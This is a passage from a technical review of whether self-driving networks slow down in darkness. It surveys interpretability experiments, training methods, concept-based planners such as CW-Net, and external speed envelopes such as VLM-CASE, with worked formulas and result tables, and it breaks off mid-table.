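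A feature's response to the picture and its effect on braking agreed only weakly. Across added stop signs, added pedestrians and lights turned red, the two had the same direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so the response accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the effect. An engineer who finds a feature that responds strongly to darkness therefore can't assume that it also slows the car.

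Some features did control braking. Turning up feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes tested, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations at the strongest setting. Yet this feature belongs to the cluster for driving fast and straight, so an engineer would not have guessed its effect on braking from its typical scenes.

The appendices list every permitted image edit, and none changes the lighting. The researchers also only turned features up, but setting a darkness feature to its daytime value normally means turning it down. All their tests were open-loop. Even the permitted edits sometimes introduced errors. In one case, the editor added a stop sign but also warped the scene and deleted parked cars. A generated night scene could contain similar errors, which could change the plan for reasons unrelated to light.

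The features also helped correct the planner's choice among its 50 paths. A small added network that took them as input reduced the error by 3.44%. A version that took the raw activations instead reduced it by 2.74%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the autoencoder.

### A car ahead and a traffic-light score

Motzkus and Bernhard studied two driving models, GTRS and iPad, which also choose among candidate paths. GTRS is easier to examine because separate outputs rate each path on progress, collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and other qualities. The researchers placed an autoencoder just before these outputs so they could trace a feature to a particular rating.

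Testing every feature exactly would have taken too much computing, so they began with an estimate:

estimated effect = slope of the output × (feature's value − feature's average value)

The slope is how much the output changes per unit of the feature. For the features with the largest estimates, they then replaced each feature's value with its average over the dataset and measured how much each output changed. For each output, they kept the links that were strong relative to its strongest link.

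Features for "a car ahead" affected every output. One of them, feature 58, even influenced the traffic-light rating. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to the recordings, in which a car close in front often means a junction with lights. A feature for darkness could become linked to speed in the same way, for example if dark roads in the recordings were empty. Patching would correctly detect that link, but the network would have learned it from a coincidence in the recordings.

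The effect of the "car ahead" features on the collision ratings also depended on the path, and was much larger for paths that would probably hit the car in front than for safe ones. A darkness feature might likewise have little effect on the rating of a slow path but a large effect on that of a fast one, so testing only the path the model chose could miss the large effect.

Their measure records the size of an effect but not its direction. This is a serious limitation for low light, because a darkness feature that speeds the car up would look the same as one that slows it down. They say that features may encode lighting or weather, but they do not identify or test such a feature.

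Motzkus and Bernhard also switched features off to improve the driving. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several outputs, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. With all three set to zero, the ratings on the NAVSIM benchmark changed as follows:

| Rating (higher is better) | Autoencoder inserted, no edit | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
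| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original model, without an autoencoder, scored 0.524 overall. Inserting the autoencoder lowered the score by 0.028, so the gain over the original model was 0.069, not the 0.096 implied by the table. With the three features switched off, the model took fewer risks and made less progress, so those features had been making it less cautious. The researchers did not compare results by day and by night, so this finding concerns caution in general rather than caution in low light. They also report no control in which they switched off three random features, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on choosing these three.

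### Turning the speed up and down

Finding a control for speed inside a network is easier than finding out what operates it. Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, worked with forecasting models, which predict where the vehicles and pedestrians around a car will go. These models receive past positions, maps and the state of traffic lights, but no camera images. The researchers collected activations for fast and slow movement, subtracted one from the other and condensed the differences into a single direction, called a control vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations changes the forecast speed:

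new activations = old activations + setting × speed vector

After the researchers refined the vector with a sparse autoencoder, a setting of −50 reduced the forecast speed by roughly 50%. Within that range, the forecast speed changed almost linearly with the setting, with a correlation of 0.993. To test whether this control was useful, they altered Waymo recordings so that vehicles moved about half as fast as the model predicted. Applying the vector at −50 reduced the average error of the model's best forecast from 3.27 m to 1.17 m.

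The speed vector is not entirely specific to speed. It lay only about 11 degrees from the direction that leads from "pedestrian" to "vehicle", presumably because vehicles are faster, so a researcher who uses it to lower a car's speed may also make the network represent the car as more like a pedestrian. The method also worked less well on another dataset. When Taş and Wagner trained the same type of model on it, a straight line explained only 28% of the variation in the response, compared with 97% for the unrefined vector on Waymo's data.

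In *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built vectors for driving style into a planner during training, which a person can then scale and combine without retraining. Because a person chooses the setting, a speed vector shows that the network has something like an internal control for speed, but not that darkness affects it. To test that, a researcher would have to change the darkness feature and check whether the activations in later layers move along the speed vector.

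Researchers have edited robots in similar ways. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reports that activating neurons associated with "slow" and "up" changed the speed and height of a robot arm's movements. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, read a property with a linear probe and then make the smallest edit that brings the reading to a chosen value:

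edit = (target reading − current reading) × w / ‖w‖²

Here w is the list of the probe's weights. If a darkness probe has the weights (0.6, 0.8) and the activations are (1, 0.5), the reading is 1. To bring it to 0, the researcher subtracts (0.6, 0.8) from the activations, which leaves (0.4, −0.3). In a simulator and on a real robot, such edits made one robot model comply better with set limits while still performing its tasks, and increased computing by about 1%. In driving, however, setting the darkness reading to 0 could leave the speed unchanged, because the probe may read activations that the planner does not use.

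Theodoridis and colleagues made a related edit in their small models for traffic images. They added a probe's direction to the activations and compared the models' scene descriptions before and after. This tests whether the models use the information, but they output text, so the test can't show an effect on speed.

A large effect can also mislead about what a representation encodes. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded robot models' activations during one task and inserted them during another. The model π0.5 then followed the recorded task's movements in 99.6% of episodes, and SmolVLA did so in 52.1%. On a real arm, the insertion redirected the robot in all 26 runs in one orientation and 18 of 26 in another, while a random edit never did. But when the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the recorded position in all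 50 runs and sometimes closed on empty air, which showed that the activations encoded a movement to fixed coordinates rather than the idea of picking up that object.

Copying too much from day to night would cause the same problem. If a researcher copied the whole last layer of a driving network from a daytime run into a nighttime run, the plan would return to 14 m/s simply because the copy included the finished daytime plan.

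### How to locate low-light caution

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that traces a driving network's response to low light to particular features, although a company may have done so privately. The existing methods are sufficient to run one:

1. Choose a model that changes its speed in the dark, and run it on matched day and night images such as those in *DarkDriving*. Keep the reported speed, the route and the random seed the same within each pair. Record the change in planned speed for every pair, since an average can hide increases and reductions that cancel out.

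2. Train an autoencoder, insert it without any edit and check that the plan stays the same. A good reconstruction is no guarantee of this. Grant and colleagues used an autoencoder on averaged activations that preserved more than 95% of their variation, but it cut a robot's success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%. A safer method is to keep the original activations and add only the intended change, h + (day value − dark value) × d, where d is the feature's direction. An edit of zero then changes nothing at all.

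3. Find the relevant layers by copying activations from the day run into the dark run, one layer and one region of the image at a time. Late layers are a sensible place to begin. In the experiment by Prasad and colleagues, editing the first 8 of 36 layers moved the path by 2 cm, and editing all of them moved it by 68 cm.

4. Rank the features in those layers by estimated effect. If the planned speed falls by 0.5 m/s for each unit of a feature, and the feature goes from 5 in the dark to 1 by day, the estimate is −0.5 × (1 − 5) = +2 m/s. Then patch the highest-ranked features exactly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses both kinds of patching to study how robot models process instructions.

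5. Patch each candidate in both directions, and keep the sign of the change. Compare it with edits of equal size to random features and to features for other things that change at night, such as headlights. The shape of the path should stay nearly the same, because an edit that also sends the car out of its lane has disturbed more than its caution.

6. Repeat the test in daytime fog and on a well-lit street at night. If turning down the darkness feature raises the speed under good street lamps, the car slows for darkness as such. If a feature for a short view carries the effect both in fog and on unlit roads, the network comes closer to the seeing-distance rule.

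7. Switch off the features found so far and measure which others gain influence, as Gong and colleagues did. If the car still slows in the dark, the search has not yet found every route.

8. Write down the expected results, as Yang and colleagues did for their Singapore scenes, and test them on roads that played no part in the search. Patching results apply only to the kind of scenes tested.

9. Run the car in a closed-loop simulator with the edit in place throughout the drive. A feature that changes one plan by 2 m/s may have a much larger or smaller effect once each new speed feeds into the next plan.

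DiffusionDrive, which planned to drive 37% faster in darkened images, would be a useful model to test first. If it associates darkness with higher speed, setting the darkness feature to its daytime value should lower the planned speed. If it speeds up because it misses objects in the dark, that edit should have little effect on speed, but restoring the features for those objects should slow the car.

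AutoVLA's average speed hardly changed, which may be because its darkness feature slows the car about as much as missing objects speeds it up. The same edits could test this. If the two effects cancel out, turning down the darkness feature should raise the planned speed, and restoring the features for missed objects should lower it by about as much.

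## Can caution be trained or built into the network?

If such tests showed that a network maintains or raises its speed in the dark, developers could change the driving it copies, penalise excessive speed during training, supply the seeing distance as an extra input, or rebuild the network so that it uses named concepts to choose its path. Researchers have tried versions of all four, though mostly for behaviour other than low-light caution.

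### More night driving

Training on more recordings from dark roads can help the network detect objects from farther away, but it will teach the network to drive more slowly there only if the recorded drivers slowed down.

When training minimises the squared error, the best prediction for a given kind of scene is the average of what drivers did there. If individual speeds vary with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, n recordings estimate that average to within about 2/√n m/s, which is 0.2 m/s for 100 recordings and 0.02 m/s for 10,000. More recordings make the estimate more precise but don't change the average speed being estimated.

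On the unlit country road with a seeing distance of 50 m, the fast automated car should drive at no more than 78 km/h. The Swedish traffic counts showed no slowing attributable to darkness. Other research is mixed, and *Effects of weather conditions, light conditions, and road lighting on vehicle speed* cites a study in which new road lighting raised speeds by about 3% compared with unlit sections. If drivers therefore drove at 97 km/h on the unlit road instead of 100, a system that imitated them perfectly would also drive at 97 km/h and would need 74 m to stop.

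### Relabelled speeds

Developers can keep the recordings and change the answers. For every moment, the software replaces the driver's speed with

new target speed = min(recorded speed, speed allowed by the seeing distance)

On the country road, the target speed drops from 100 to 78 km/h. Slowing by that much takes about four seconds with gentle braking of 1.5 m/s², so the software also has to recompute every position along the car's path.

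The inputs also need attention, because the car in the original recordings is always doing about 100 km/h on this road. A network trained on the new targets learns to brake from 100 km/h but has no example of what to do once it reaches 78, so it might speed up again. Developers could copy each recorded moment, change the car's speed in the copy to 78 km/h, and set the target to holding that speed.

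The hardest part is finding the seeing distance for each recording. As with the labels for a short-view probe, it has to come from separate tests of the same system, and any error in it makes the target speed wrong. If the tests give 50 m but the true distance is 40 m, the right speed is 69 km/h, and the network learns to drive 9 km/h too fast.

In a simulator, engineers can change the driver that the network copies instead of changing the labels. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) worked with a network that learns in CARLA by copying an "expert", a hand-written driving program. The expert receives the exact position and speed of everything in the simulated town, even in the dark. The researchers made it drive slower at night and in heavy rain, ignore road users that the network's cameras could not show given the weather and time of day, and brake near visible hazards instead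 of relying on exact forecasts of their motion.

The network then drove better with the same architecture and the same amount of data. Its driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with deductions for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on routes of about 2 km and from 83.6 to 84.9 on routes of about 150 m. The expert scored 73 on the longer routes before and after the changes, so it had become easier to copy but no better at driving.

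Nguyen and colleagues tested the changes together and gave no separate score for night driving, so it is unknown how much the lower night speed contributed. They also did not train their models for real roads on the cautious speeds. When they combined simulated and real recordings, they used the simulated ones only to teach the network what was in the scene. They left out the expert's driving because its style differed from that of the human drivers. They consider it an open question whether the approach works with human demonstrations.

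### A penalty for excess speed

A penalty leaves the recorded speeds alone and adds a second term to the loss:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ‖² + λ (1/N) Σᵢ max(0, vᵢ − mᵢ)²

The first term is the imitation loss. The second term penalizes speeding, where vᵢ is the speed the network plans at moment i and mᵢ is the maximum speed that the seeing distance allows. The penalty is zero when the planned speed is within the limit and grows with the square of the excess. The weight λ sets the trade-off between imitation error and speeding.

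Take a single dark scene in which the driver did 100 km/h and the rule allows 78. Considering speed alone, the total loss is lowest at

v = (100 + 78λ) / (1 + λ)

| Weight λ | Planned speed, km/h | Excess over the limit, km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 22 |
| 1 | 89 | 11 |
| 4 | 82.4 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 80.2 | 2.2 |
| 99 | 78.2 | 0.2 |

No finite weight removes the excess completely, because a squared penalty becomes very weak close to the limit. Penalising the excess itself instead of its square would remove it in this scene if the weight were at least 44.

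However, a real network uses the same weights for all scenes. In the first section's two-weight network, one correction from a dark example also lowered the predicted speed in daylight. A large λ can have the same effect, because driving slower everywhere is one way to avoid the penalty, and the daytime recordings that would correct this have relatively less influence on training. With a small λ, the car stays close to human speed. Developers usually choose λ by training several versions and comparing how they drive, so the choice depends on what the comparison measures.

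### What a reward for red lights did

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, provides a measured example for traffic lights. The team first trained a "teacher" driving network by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic built from real recordings. They then trained a second network, whose only sensors are cameras, to copy the teacher's paths.

Every fifth of a second, the teacher receives a reward of

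reward = event penalty + goal bonus + (1/110) × q₁ × q₂ × … × q₆

where a collision costs 1 point, leaving the road costs 2 or more depending on speed, and reaching the goal earns 0.5. If such an event ends the run, only the penalty counts. The six q values lie between 0 and 1 and rate matters such as comfort, lane-keeping and speeding. Because the formula multiplies them, the car cannot make up for speeding by keeping neatly to its lane.

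This reward does not include red lights. In a separate experiment, the team added a reward for obeying them and compared the result with an otherwise similar policy. Three sets of test scenes, each run with replayed traffic and with traffic that reacts to the car, gave six overall scores:

| Measure | Without the reward | With the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Red-light violations | 3.88% | 2.03% |
| Standard scenes, replayed traffic | 94.29 | 93.08 |
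| Standard scenes, reacting traffic | 93.19 | 91.35 |
| Hard scenes, replayed traffic | 84.85 | 81.71 |
| Hard scenes, reacting traffic | 85.65 | 82.96 |
| Random scenes, replayed traffic | 93.79 | 92.36 |
| Random scenes, reacting traffic | 93.09 | 91.79 |

The violation rate covers only scenes in which the human driver obeyed the light. In 10,000 such scenes, the reward reduced the expected number of red-light violations from 388 to 203. A stronger reward might have lowered it further, but this kind of training changes how often a behaviour occurs and does not forbid it.

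All six scores fell because they count progress but not red-light violations. A developer who chose between the two versions by score would have picked the one that runs more red lights. Low-light caution could lower scores in the same way, since a car that slows on a dark, empty road loses progress in the test and gains nothing.

Adding a seeing-distance limit to this teacher would also require new inputs. The teacher receives the positions of other road users, a map and the state of the traffic lights, but no images and no light level. It therefore cannot drive differently in the dark, and the camera network that copies it gets no examples of doing so. Developers could fix this with a method similar to that of Nguyen and colleagues, by withholding from the teacher everything beyond the cameras' seeing distance.

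A fast teacher would then hit pedestrians who appeared late, so it could learn caution without any speed limit, but the reward makes this unlikely unless such pedestrians are common. Future rewards lose 1% of their value with each step, so a goal reached after 10 seconds is worth 0.303 and after 11 seconds 0.288. Arriving one second later therefore lowers the total reward by 0.015, while a collision at 10 seconds lowers it by about 1.2, including all the later rewards the car loses. Slowing down that much increases the expected reward only if it prevents a collision in more than about one drive in 80, and people on unlit roads are far rarer than that.

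The Xiaomi team had the same difficulty with vehicles braking suddenly in front of the car, which seldom happens in recordings, so it simulated these events. The simulator marks 3% of the vehicles ahead, and each marked vehicle has a 5% chance of starting an emergency stop at every step. Developers could simulate pedestrians in the dark just as often, or penalise the speed directly.

### The seeing distance as an input

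Some networks may fail to slow down because they do not extract the light level from the image. Developers can give the network the light level as a separate number, or an estimate of how far the car can see. They can also train an intermediate part of the network to estimate that distance for the later parts to use.

Traffic lights again provide a comparison. When the Xiaomi team added the colour of each light to the teacher's inputs, all six scores rose, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. But the policy that ran red lights in 3.88% of scenes already had this input, so supplying the colour of the light did not make the car always obey it.

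A network may have a good statistical reason to ignore a new number. Suppose the two-weight network receives the seeing distance d as a third input:

predicted speed = w₁b + w₂v + w₃d

If the recorded drivers chose the same speed whether they could see 50 m or 200 m, using the visible distance d only adds error, so training moves its weight w₃ toward zero. d becomes useful once relabelled speeds or a penalty make the correct output depend on it.

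Where the seeing distance enters the network also matters. In the older design that Nguyen and colleagues started from, a late stage used the next point on the route to compute the path, while another part predicted the speed without that point. If developers fed the seeing distance only into such a path stage, it could not affect the speed.

The same design relied too heavily on the route point for steering. When the point lay in the next lane, the car steered sharply toward it and ignored hazards. The researchers removed the late stage and supplied the point together with the scene information, which raised the score on the longer routes from 34.1 to 40.7.

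Relying too much on a seeing-distance input would also be dangerous, because a faulty estimate of 200 m on a dark road would make the car drive as it would in daylight. In *More Than Meets the Eye*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) studied driving models that are also built on language models and receive the car's speed and recent path as text. When the researchers falsely told one model that the car was also drifting sideways at 10% of its speed, the end of its three-second plan moved by 5.9 m on average, about twice as far as the drift would have carried the car. The plan shifted this much even though the camera images showed no drift.

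Developers can test for both faults by changing the seeing-distance input while keeping the images the same. When the distance is reduced, the planned speed should fall by roughly the amount the stopping formula gives. This works like editing activations inside the network, except that developers don't have to search for the right feature first.

### Deciding through named concepts

Designers can route the whole decision through concepts that people understand, instead of supplying one number. Kenny, Tomov, Shah and colleagues, from MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional, built such a system, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). They first described it in 2024 and published it in *Nature* in September 2026.

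CW-Net sits in the middle of an existing planner. The planner's early layers turn sensor data into a summary of the surroundings, and CW-Net's classifier converts that summary into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The final stage then uses these scores to rate the possible paths. In outline:

concept scores = classifier(summary of the surroundings)

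rating of a path = final stage(concept scores, path)

The researchers trained the classifier on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. They also trained CW-Net to reproduce the original planner's decisions, so that adding explanations would not make the driving worse. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, puts the difference in driving performance at less than 1%. He calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the final stage acts only on the concepts. A heatmap or a probe, by contrast, describes a network without affecting how it drives.

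The team installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and drove it on a private track with a safety driver, who could watch the concept scores on a display. The planner was an earlier, experimental version with known gaps. On one part of the track the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The display showed a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. The car still stopped after the researchers took the cone away.

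In the other, more worrying case, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, so the driver assumed the planner had responded to the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" was low, and the driver became more careful. The investigators later found that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist but the experimental planner did not use cyclist data. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a backup system had applied the brakes. Someone watching only the car's movements would have counted every stop as a success.

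Larger online studies tested whether the concepts help people predict what a car will do. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that one study had nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. Another, with 99 participants, used recordings made on public roads while a person drove the car, and compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. The concepts improved people's predictions, including for surprising events. The studies did not test whether better predictions prevent crashes. The drivers on the track also needed time to interpret the scores.

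None of the concepts that MIT News and Tomov name concerns lighting. "Dark road" or "short view" could in principle be added, but CW-Net can only classify what is in the planner's summary, and the cyclist case shows how easily something can be missing from that summary. If the planner received a list of detected objects and no measure of light, a "dark road" score would be a guess based on other clues, such as sparse traffic.

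Adding a concept would not by itself make the car cautious either. CW-Net learns to reproduce the original planner's decisions, so if that planner holds its speed in the dark, CW-Net would do the same while displaying "dark road". The display would at least make the missing caution visible. To add the caution, developers could constrain the final stage so that a higher "short view" score can only lower the ratings of fast paths. A named concept makes this constraint easy to write, but the car would still drive too fast whenever the classifier failed to detect the short view, and CW-Net's classifier does make errors.

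### What a concept score can hide

A score such as 0.92 contains more information than a yes or no, and a network can use the extra digits for something other than the named concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes this problem, known as information leakage, and warns that a model with leakage may only appear interpretable.

Suppose that a network has a single concept, "short view", and that training rewards it both for classifying the view correctly and for matching human speeds. Two dark roads both have a short view. Drivers usually do 60 km/h on one and 90 on the other. The classifier could output 0.92 for the first road and 0.98 for the second, and the final stage could compute

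speed = 60 + 500 × (score − 0.92)

The resulting speeds are 60 and 90 km/h. The classification is correct both times, and the final stage uses only the concept. But the last digits of the score now encode the speed at which people usually drive, so the car goes faster on the road with the higher displayed score for a short view.

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before the final stage closes this channel, because both roads then produce the same input. Rounding also removes legitimate information, such as how sure the classifier is, and a planner with many concepts might still use unusual combinations of them as a code. CW-Net's scores are probabilities, so leakage is possible there too. To test for it, developers could round the scores and see how much the driving changes. They could also train one model to predict the usual human speed from the scores and another to predict it from the true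 yes-or-no labels. If the first model is much more accurate, the scores contain information beyond the concepts.

### Reasons written before the plan

Driving models built on language models can write a paragraph of reasoning before they plan. This paragraph can describe a condition that isn't on a predefined list of concepts, for instance that the lamps are out beyond the next bend. The reasoning is useful for caution only if the plan depends on it.

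Song and colleagues tested this with about 50,000 driving scenes from nuPlan, a public collection of recordings. They trained versions of the same language model with different inputs and outputs, and also altered the images or the reasoning while one version was running. The scores are for three seconds of closed-loop driving, with other traffic following the recording:

| Version or change | Closed-loop score |
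|---|---|
| Writes its reasoning, then plans | 92.38 |
| Plans without reasoning | 92.60 |
| Plans with neither reasoning nor images | 92.54 |
| Reasoning altered to contain a contradictory decision | 92.17 |
| Images replaced with those of a contradictory scene | 92.27 |
| Reasoning and images, but no speed, past path or navigation | 79.19 |

The reasoning made almost no difference to the score, even when it contained the wrong decision. Only removing the car's own speed, history and route lowered the score substantially. The images and the reasoning might matter more in tests longer than three seconds. The result is still discouraging for low light, for the same reason that VAD's near-normal plans from blank images are.

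In another test, the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path, so that a merge from the left looked like one from the right. In every case they inspected, the model still wrote correct reasons for a left turn but planned a right turn. Reinforcement learning did not repair the connection between the written reasons and the planned path, although it rewarded the model for writing out its reasoning and planning accurately. The closed-loop score after this training was 91.74.

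The way the researchers produced the training examples may be part of the explanation. They gave a language model, GPT-4.1, each scene and the path that the human driver went on to take, and had it write a justification for that path. Because the reasons were written to fit the path, the driving model could learn to produce both without deriving one from the other.

The connection was also weak in the models that Manalu and colleagues tested. Those models did use their cameras, so reliance on the car's own motion cannot be the only explanation.

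Better examples of reasoning may not help. In September, Motional (2026) released nuReasoning, a dataset built around reasoning in rare driving situations. But the justifications in Song and colleagues' data were already good. Human reviewers checked about 5,000 of them and sent back two.

CW-Net's structure avoids the problem because its final stage receives no other description of the surroundings. A reasoning model could do the same if its planner did not receive the images or the car's recent motion. The text would then have to contain everything needed to place the car accurately in its lane. Song and colleagues' model scored 13 points lower without the speed, history and route, even though it could still use the images.

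## Can a separate rule outside the network impose caution?

Relabelled speeds, penalties and named concepts all change the network or its inputs, and the car's speed still comes from the network. Engineers can also leave the network as it is and limit what the car may do. The network proposes a path and a speed, a detector estimates how far the car can see, and a few lines of written code cap the speed:

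actual speed = min(proposed speed, speed allowed by the seeing distance)

The permitted speeds form a simple safety envelope, a set of actions that the car must stay within. If the network proposes 97 km/h on the unlit country road and the detector reports a seeing distance of 50 m, the code lowers the speed to 78 km/h, which it calculates from that distance and the fast automated car's reaction time and braking. The network doesn't have to represent darkness, and nobody has to find a feature for darkness inside it.

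The rule now depends on the detector's accuracy. If the detector reports 100 m when the true distance is 50 m, the code allows 114 km/h and the car continues at 97 km/h. When a pedestrian then comes into view at 50 m, the car brakes as hard as it can but still hits them at 61 km/h.

### Planning for a stopped car just out of sight

Taş and Stiller (2018), in *Limited Visibility and Uncertainty Aware Motion Planning for Automated Driving*, built such a limit into a hand-written planner. On an open road with nothing in view, the planner assumes that a vehicle is standing just beyond the visible range, perhaps at the end of a traffic jam. The car has to be able to stop before it gets there:

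expected stopping point + k × uncertainty ≤ visible range − gap at standstill

The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the stopping point, which depends on how accurately the car measures its own position and speed. A larger k makes a collision less likely. In the simulation, the car drove at 9.69 m/s (35 km/h) instead of the desired 13.89 m/s (50 km/h) to satisfy the inequality. The lower speed roughly halves the braking distance.

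The car follows its old plan while it computes a new one, so the inequality has to hold for twice the planning delay, or 1.5 seconds in one of the paper's examples. If it only had to hold at the present moment, the car could speed up and break the rule before the next plan was ready.

Anyone can check a written rule like this one, and this one contains an error. Taş and Stiller calculate the uncertainty of the braking distance by multiplying the uncertainty of the speed by 2. The correct multiplier is the speed divided by the deceleration. With braking of 6 m/s², that is 2 at 12 m/s but 3.3 at 20 m/s. With k = 3 and errors of 0.3 m in position and 0.2 m/s in speed, the safety margin at 20 m/s should be 2.2 m instead of 1.5 m. The difference is small, and an engineer can correct the error by changing one line.

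Taş and Stiller assume that the sensors miss nothing within a set range, but darkness puts that in doubt. They also consider only other vehicles, not pedestrians. Their optimisation software could not enforce strict limits, so they approximated the limits with penalties that rise steeply near the boundary. The software starts each calculation from a plan that ends in full braking, so the car stops safely if the calculation fails.

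### Slowing early or braking late

A speed cap that only reacts to the current seeing distance can make a car brake hard unnecessarily. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) simulated a car approaching a hill crest that hid the road beyond. The car started at 14 m/s with a target of 15 m/s, and its seeing distance shrank from 50 to 15 m. With their braking limit of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the stopping formula gives a maximum speed of 11.3 m/s at a seeing distance of 15 m.

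The researchers compared three versions of the planner. The first ignored hidden vehicles, kept its speed and could not stop for a stationary vehicle behind the crest. The second added an outside safety filter, which checked each plan against vehicles that might be hidden. The filter changed nothing for two seconds, then triggered emergency braking whether or not a vehicle was there. When the road was empty, the car then accelerated rapidly until the filter restricted it again. The third version took the filter's future limits into account while planning. It slowed smoothly before the crest and could still stop in time.

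A speed cap based only on the present seeing distance would drop too late where a row of street lamps ends. Suppose a car doing 100 km/h will be able to see only 50 m ahead once it passes the last lamp, so that its limit there is 78 km/h. With gentle braking of 1.5 m/s², it has to start slowing about 100 m before the last lamp. If the cap drops later than that, the car will brake hard in front of any vehicle following it. To slow the car early, the code needs a map of the lamps or a forecast from the camera, and the network needs the coming limit as an input, so the cap is no longer entirely separate from the network.

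Nyberg and colleagues also assume perfect detection within the line of sight. They suggest treating a margin at the edge of the visible area as hidden, but this would help only if the margin were at least as large as the actual loss of visibility.

### Scene labels that set the limits

The most developed envelope of this kind adapts to the weather, the road surface and the light. It comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, who are not the Wisconsin group that darkened the nuScenes images. They use a vision-language model but do not let it drive. Every two seconds it receives the front camera's image and outputs four labels:

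| Label | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Road surface | dry, wet or covered in snow |
| Weather | clear, heavy rain or dense fog |
| Time of day | day or night |
| Artificial light | none, partial or strong |

Written code turns the labels into two numbers, a friction coefficient and a visibility index. The friction coefficient depends on the road surface and is 0.8 when dry, 0.4 when wet and 0.2 on snow. The visibility index, o, is between 0 and 1. It is the average of the scores assigned to the weather and time of day, and at night it also includes the score for artificial light.

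Friction limits how hard the car may brake and steer together, because a tyre that is already using its grip to turn has less left for braking. It also limits the speed in curves and the room the car needs to stay in its lane. Visibility affects only the required gap to the vehicle ahead:

required gap = distance covered before braking + own braking distance − braking distance of the vehicle ahead + margin

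margin = (d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α

Here v is the car's speed, d₀ is a fixed distance, τ is a time that makes the margin grow with speed, and α is an exponent between 0 and 1. A separate controller recalculates steering and acceleration 20 times a second and may choose any values within the limits.

After extra training on images from the CARLA simulator, the model got all four labels right in 98.3% of simulated test images. Before that training, it did so in only 42.5%, and most of the errors came from confusing the weather and the amount of artificial light. At one set of labels every two seconds, a 1.7% error rate still means about 30 sets with an error in an hour of driving, and real camera images may cause more. The labels can also be out of date. The model needs 1.18 seconds per image, so if the street lamps end just after it receives one, the limits may not change for about 3.2 seconds. At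 90 km/h, the car covers 80 m in that time.

### How the index treats darkness

An average is a poor measure of how far the car can see. The margin disappears on a clear day, so clear weather must score 1. The researchers give a clear, strongly lit night an index of 0.83, which is possible only if night scores at least about 0.5. A clear night with no artificial light therefore has an index of at least about 0.5, the value they give a rainy night with partial lighting. Clear air makes up for the missing light in the average, but it doesn't let the car see beyond its headlights on an unlit road.

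The exponent causes a further problem. Yang, Li and colleagues write that a moderate loss of visibility should add little to the margin and a severe loss should add most of it. An exponent below 1 has the opposite effect. With invented values of 5 m for d₀ and 1.5 seconds for τ, the margin at 90 km/h is:

| Visibility index | Margin with α = 0.5, m | Margin with α = 1, m | Margin with α = 2, m |
|---|---|---|---|
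| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 13.4 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 21.3 | 10.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 30.1 | 21.3 | 10.6 |
| 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 |

With an exponent of 0.5, losing the first tenth of visibility widens the gap more than losing the second half. Only an exponent above 1, which the formula excludes, would produce the behaviour described.

The measured gaps have the same shape. In one group of tests, the car followed a vehicle driving at constant speed on two simulated maps, at speeds from 40 to 90 km/h. For comparison, a controller with a fixed envelope used the same safety rules but always assumed a dry road and perfect visibility:

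| Condition | Average gap, VLM-CASE, m | Average gap, fixed envelope, m |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 24.0 | 23.9 |
| Clear night, strong lighting | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Clear night, partial lighting | 44.2 | 23.9 |
| Clear night, no lighting | 47.6 | 24.0 |
| Foggy day | 41.3 | 23.8 |

Going from day to a well-lit night added 14.7 m, but removing all the lamps added only another 8.9 m. The seeing-distance rule would add less for the first change and more for the second, since good lamps preserve most of a car's view. VLM-CASE is closer to the rule "always drive more carefully at night", with a small addition for unlit roads.

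VLM-MPC, another controller in the comparison, also used a vision-language model but had no envelope. On the faster map at 90 km/h, it kept a gap of 72 to 76 m in every condition, whereas the VLM-CASE gap grew from 36 m by day to 66 m on the darkest night. Keeping a long gap in all conditions doesn't require a reliable estimate of the light, but it takes up extra road space on every clear day.

### Friction did most of the work

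The hardest tests had the vehicle ahead brake suddenly to a halt. A run counted as a failure if the car left its lane or stopped too close. Each controller drove 18 runs in each of three conditions, and the researchers also tested versions of VLM-CASE that adapted to friction or to visibility alone:

| Controller | Dry road, clear day | Wet road, rainy night, partial lighting | Snow, clear night, strong lighting | All 54 runs |
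|---|---|---|---|---|
| No envelope | 100% | 50% | 5.6% | 51.9% |
| VLM-MPC | 100% | 77.8% | 50% | 75.9% |
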